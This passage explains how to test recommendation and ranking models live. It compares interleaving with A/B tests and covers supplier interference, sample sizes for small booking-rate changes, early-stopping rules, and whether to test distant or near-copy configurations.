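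Each user in an interleaving test sees results from both models, so the test can't show whether one model brings people back the next month. It can also hide a difference in speed. If one model takes 40% longer, the whole merged page is delayed, which affects both models equally. DoorDash therefore runs a parallel A/B test to compare the speed of merged pages with that of ordinary ones.

Supplier effects are hard to measure with either kind of test because the groups share the same stock. Suppose the new model's group gains 50 bookings by reaching good homes first, and the old model's group loses those 50. The A/B test would show a gap of 100 bookings, but a full release would add none. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) notes that such interference can substantially bias randomised experiments. Tests can also underestimate the true effect. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference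 Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) finds that a related interleaving design for sellers typically does so when a pacing algorithm dampens changes.

A small test also understates how much a full release would hurt individual suppliers. A supplier that would lose half its displays after a full release loses only 2.5% of them in a test on 5% of users.

### How many users an A/B test needs

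*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a booking, each group needs

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

users, where $p$ is the base rate and $d$ is the absolute difference. At a base rate of 3%, a relative fall of 6.87% is a drop of 0.206 percentage points, so $n=16\times0.03\times0.97/0.00206^2$, or about 110,000. The table adds the time required by a site that can put 10,000 new users a day into the test, half in each group. The largest and smallest falls are the click loss on NP3 and Airbnb's booking loss.

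| Relative fall | Users per group | Time at 10,000 new users a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6.87% | 110,000 | 22 days |
| 2% | 1.3 million | 8.5 months |
| 0.67% | 11.5 million | 6.3 years |

The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the fall it must detect, so detecting a fall one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many users. A test with 110,000 users per group is nearly useless for detecting the 0.67% fall, because the worse model would appear better 39% of the time.

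Small services therefore cannot detect some harmful differences. With 10,000 users per group, a shop can reliably detect only a fall of about 23% or more in its booking rate. Even if its two groups book at exactly the same rate, the 95% interval includes a fall of 15%. Repeated observations help somewhat. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) estimates that a newsletter recommender needs 750 to 800 users per group to detect an odds ratio of 1.3. But from a base rate of 3%, that odds ratio would mean a rise to 3.9%, which is far larger than the changes at Airbnb.

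Interleaving would make some of these differences detectable. Dividing the 23 million users across both groups by Airbnb's factor of 50 leaves 460,000, which is feasible for a medium-sized site but still too many for a small one.

### When to stop the test

Companies often run the A/B test on a small share of traffic for a fixed period. *OneLatent* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the video app Kuaishou in September 2026, with 5% of traffic in each group. Advertising spend rose by 5.2%, and the company then released the system to all traffic.

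*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that peeking, or watching the results and stopping when they look convincing, raises the false-positive rate. If a team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, two identical models will appear to differ in about 19% of tests.

A stopping rule fixes in advance which results end the test. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule developed at Meta that estimates each day, from the fifth day on, how likely the finished test is to succeed. The test stops early if that probability is very high or very low. Otherwise it runs to the planned end and the usual threshold applies. On about 2,000 past experiments, the rule cut the average length from 14 days to eight, with a permitted false-positive rate of 10%. A lucky run makes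 early stopping more likely, so tests that stop early tend to overstate the effect and their estimates need a correction.

Other methods let a team check the results at any time, but they need a larger maximum sample. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, puts this maximum at two to three times the fixed sample size under realistic conditions. The 110,000 users would become 220,000 to 330,000, and the 11.5 million would become 23 to 35 million, although a test of a large effect would usually end well before the maximum.

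DoorDash recommends limiting an interleaving test to 2–5% of traffic and switching the new ranker off automatically if key metrics fall.

### Which tied configurations to test

A team first has to decide how many of its tied configurations to test live. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), an offline model ranked 50 versions of a message, and the version it ranked first finished 43rd in the live test. Six AI-refined versions beat the best human-written one, and the model had placed none of them in its top ten but five in its top 30. This result supports testing a wide shortlist, although it comes from messages rather than ranking models.

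Interleaving makes it practical to test many candidates. Bi and colleagues compared ten Amazon rankers in all 45 possible pairs and ordered them using the significant results. One labelled C, presumably the current system, beat the other nine, and five of those nine were indistinguishable from one another. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used the same approach for five recommenders on a research-data site. A team that only wants to know whether any candidate beats the current system needs just one comparison per candidate. Serving several settings from one model, as OTTO did, also reduces hosting costs.

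If only a few candidates can be tested, one option is to choose those whose lists differ most from the current system's. They have the most room to improve on it, and their effects are easier to detect. Suppose one candidate changes six of ten results and another changes two. If every changed slot has the same small effect in the same direction, the first candidate's total effect is three times as large, and testing it takes a ninth as many users. If the slots' effects are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, testing it takes about a third as many.

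*PEAR* gives one example of a wider search working better than a search near the existing settings. On one task, two rounds of search near those settings yielded six candidates for live testing, none of which produced a significant gain. A wider search then found a setting that raised orders by 3.3%. The wider search also tried more settings, so distance from the existing settings may not be the only reason it worked better.

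The opposite choice is to test the configuration nearest the current system. Most of its results already have live data, so a surprise like the one that reduced Airbnb's bookings is less likely. It also disrupts suppliers less. But a near-copy offers little improvement, and a test of it will usually be inconclusive.

Whether to test a distant configuration or a near-copy depends largely on how good the distant ones are on average. Suppose both kinds have normally distributed effects on bookings, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1% for distant configurations and 0.2% for near-copies. If a perfect test let the team keep only improvements, testing one distant configuration would gain 0.40% on average and testing one near-copy would gain 0.08%. If the distant ones instead lose 1% on average, with the same spread, because they promote too many poor unlabelled items, their expected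 gain is also 0.08%. Even then, the near-copy's gain is mostly theoretical, since detecting a 0.2% change at a 3% base rate takes about 130 million users per group.

A site with enough traffic has more reason to test distant configurations than near ones, provided that the distant ones pass the behavioural tests first and differ from the current system by more than retraining alone would produce. They should also differ from one another, because testing a second, nearly identical candidate would add little information. A small service that can't detect a moderate loss is better off keeping its current model or, if it has to replace that model, choosing the nearest tied configuration.
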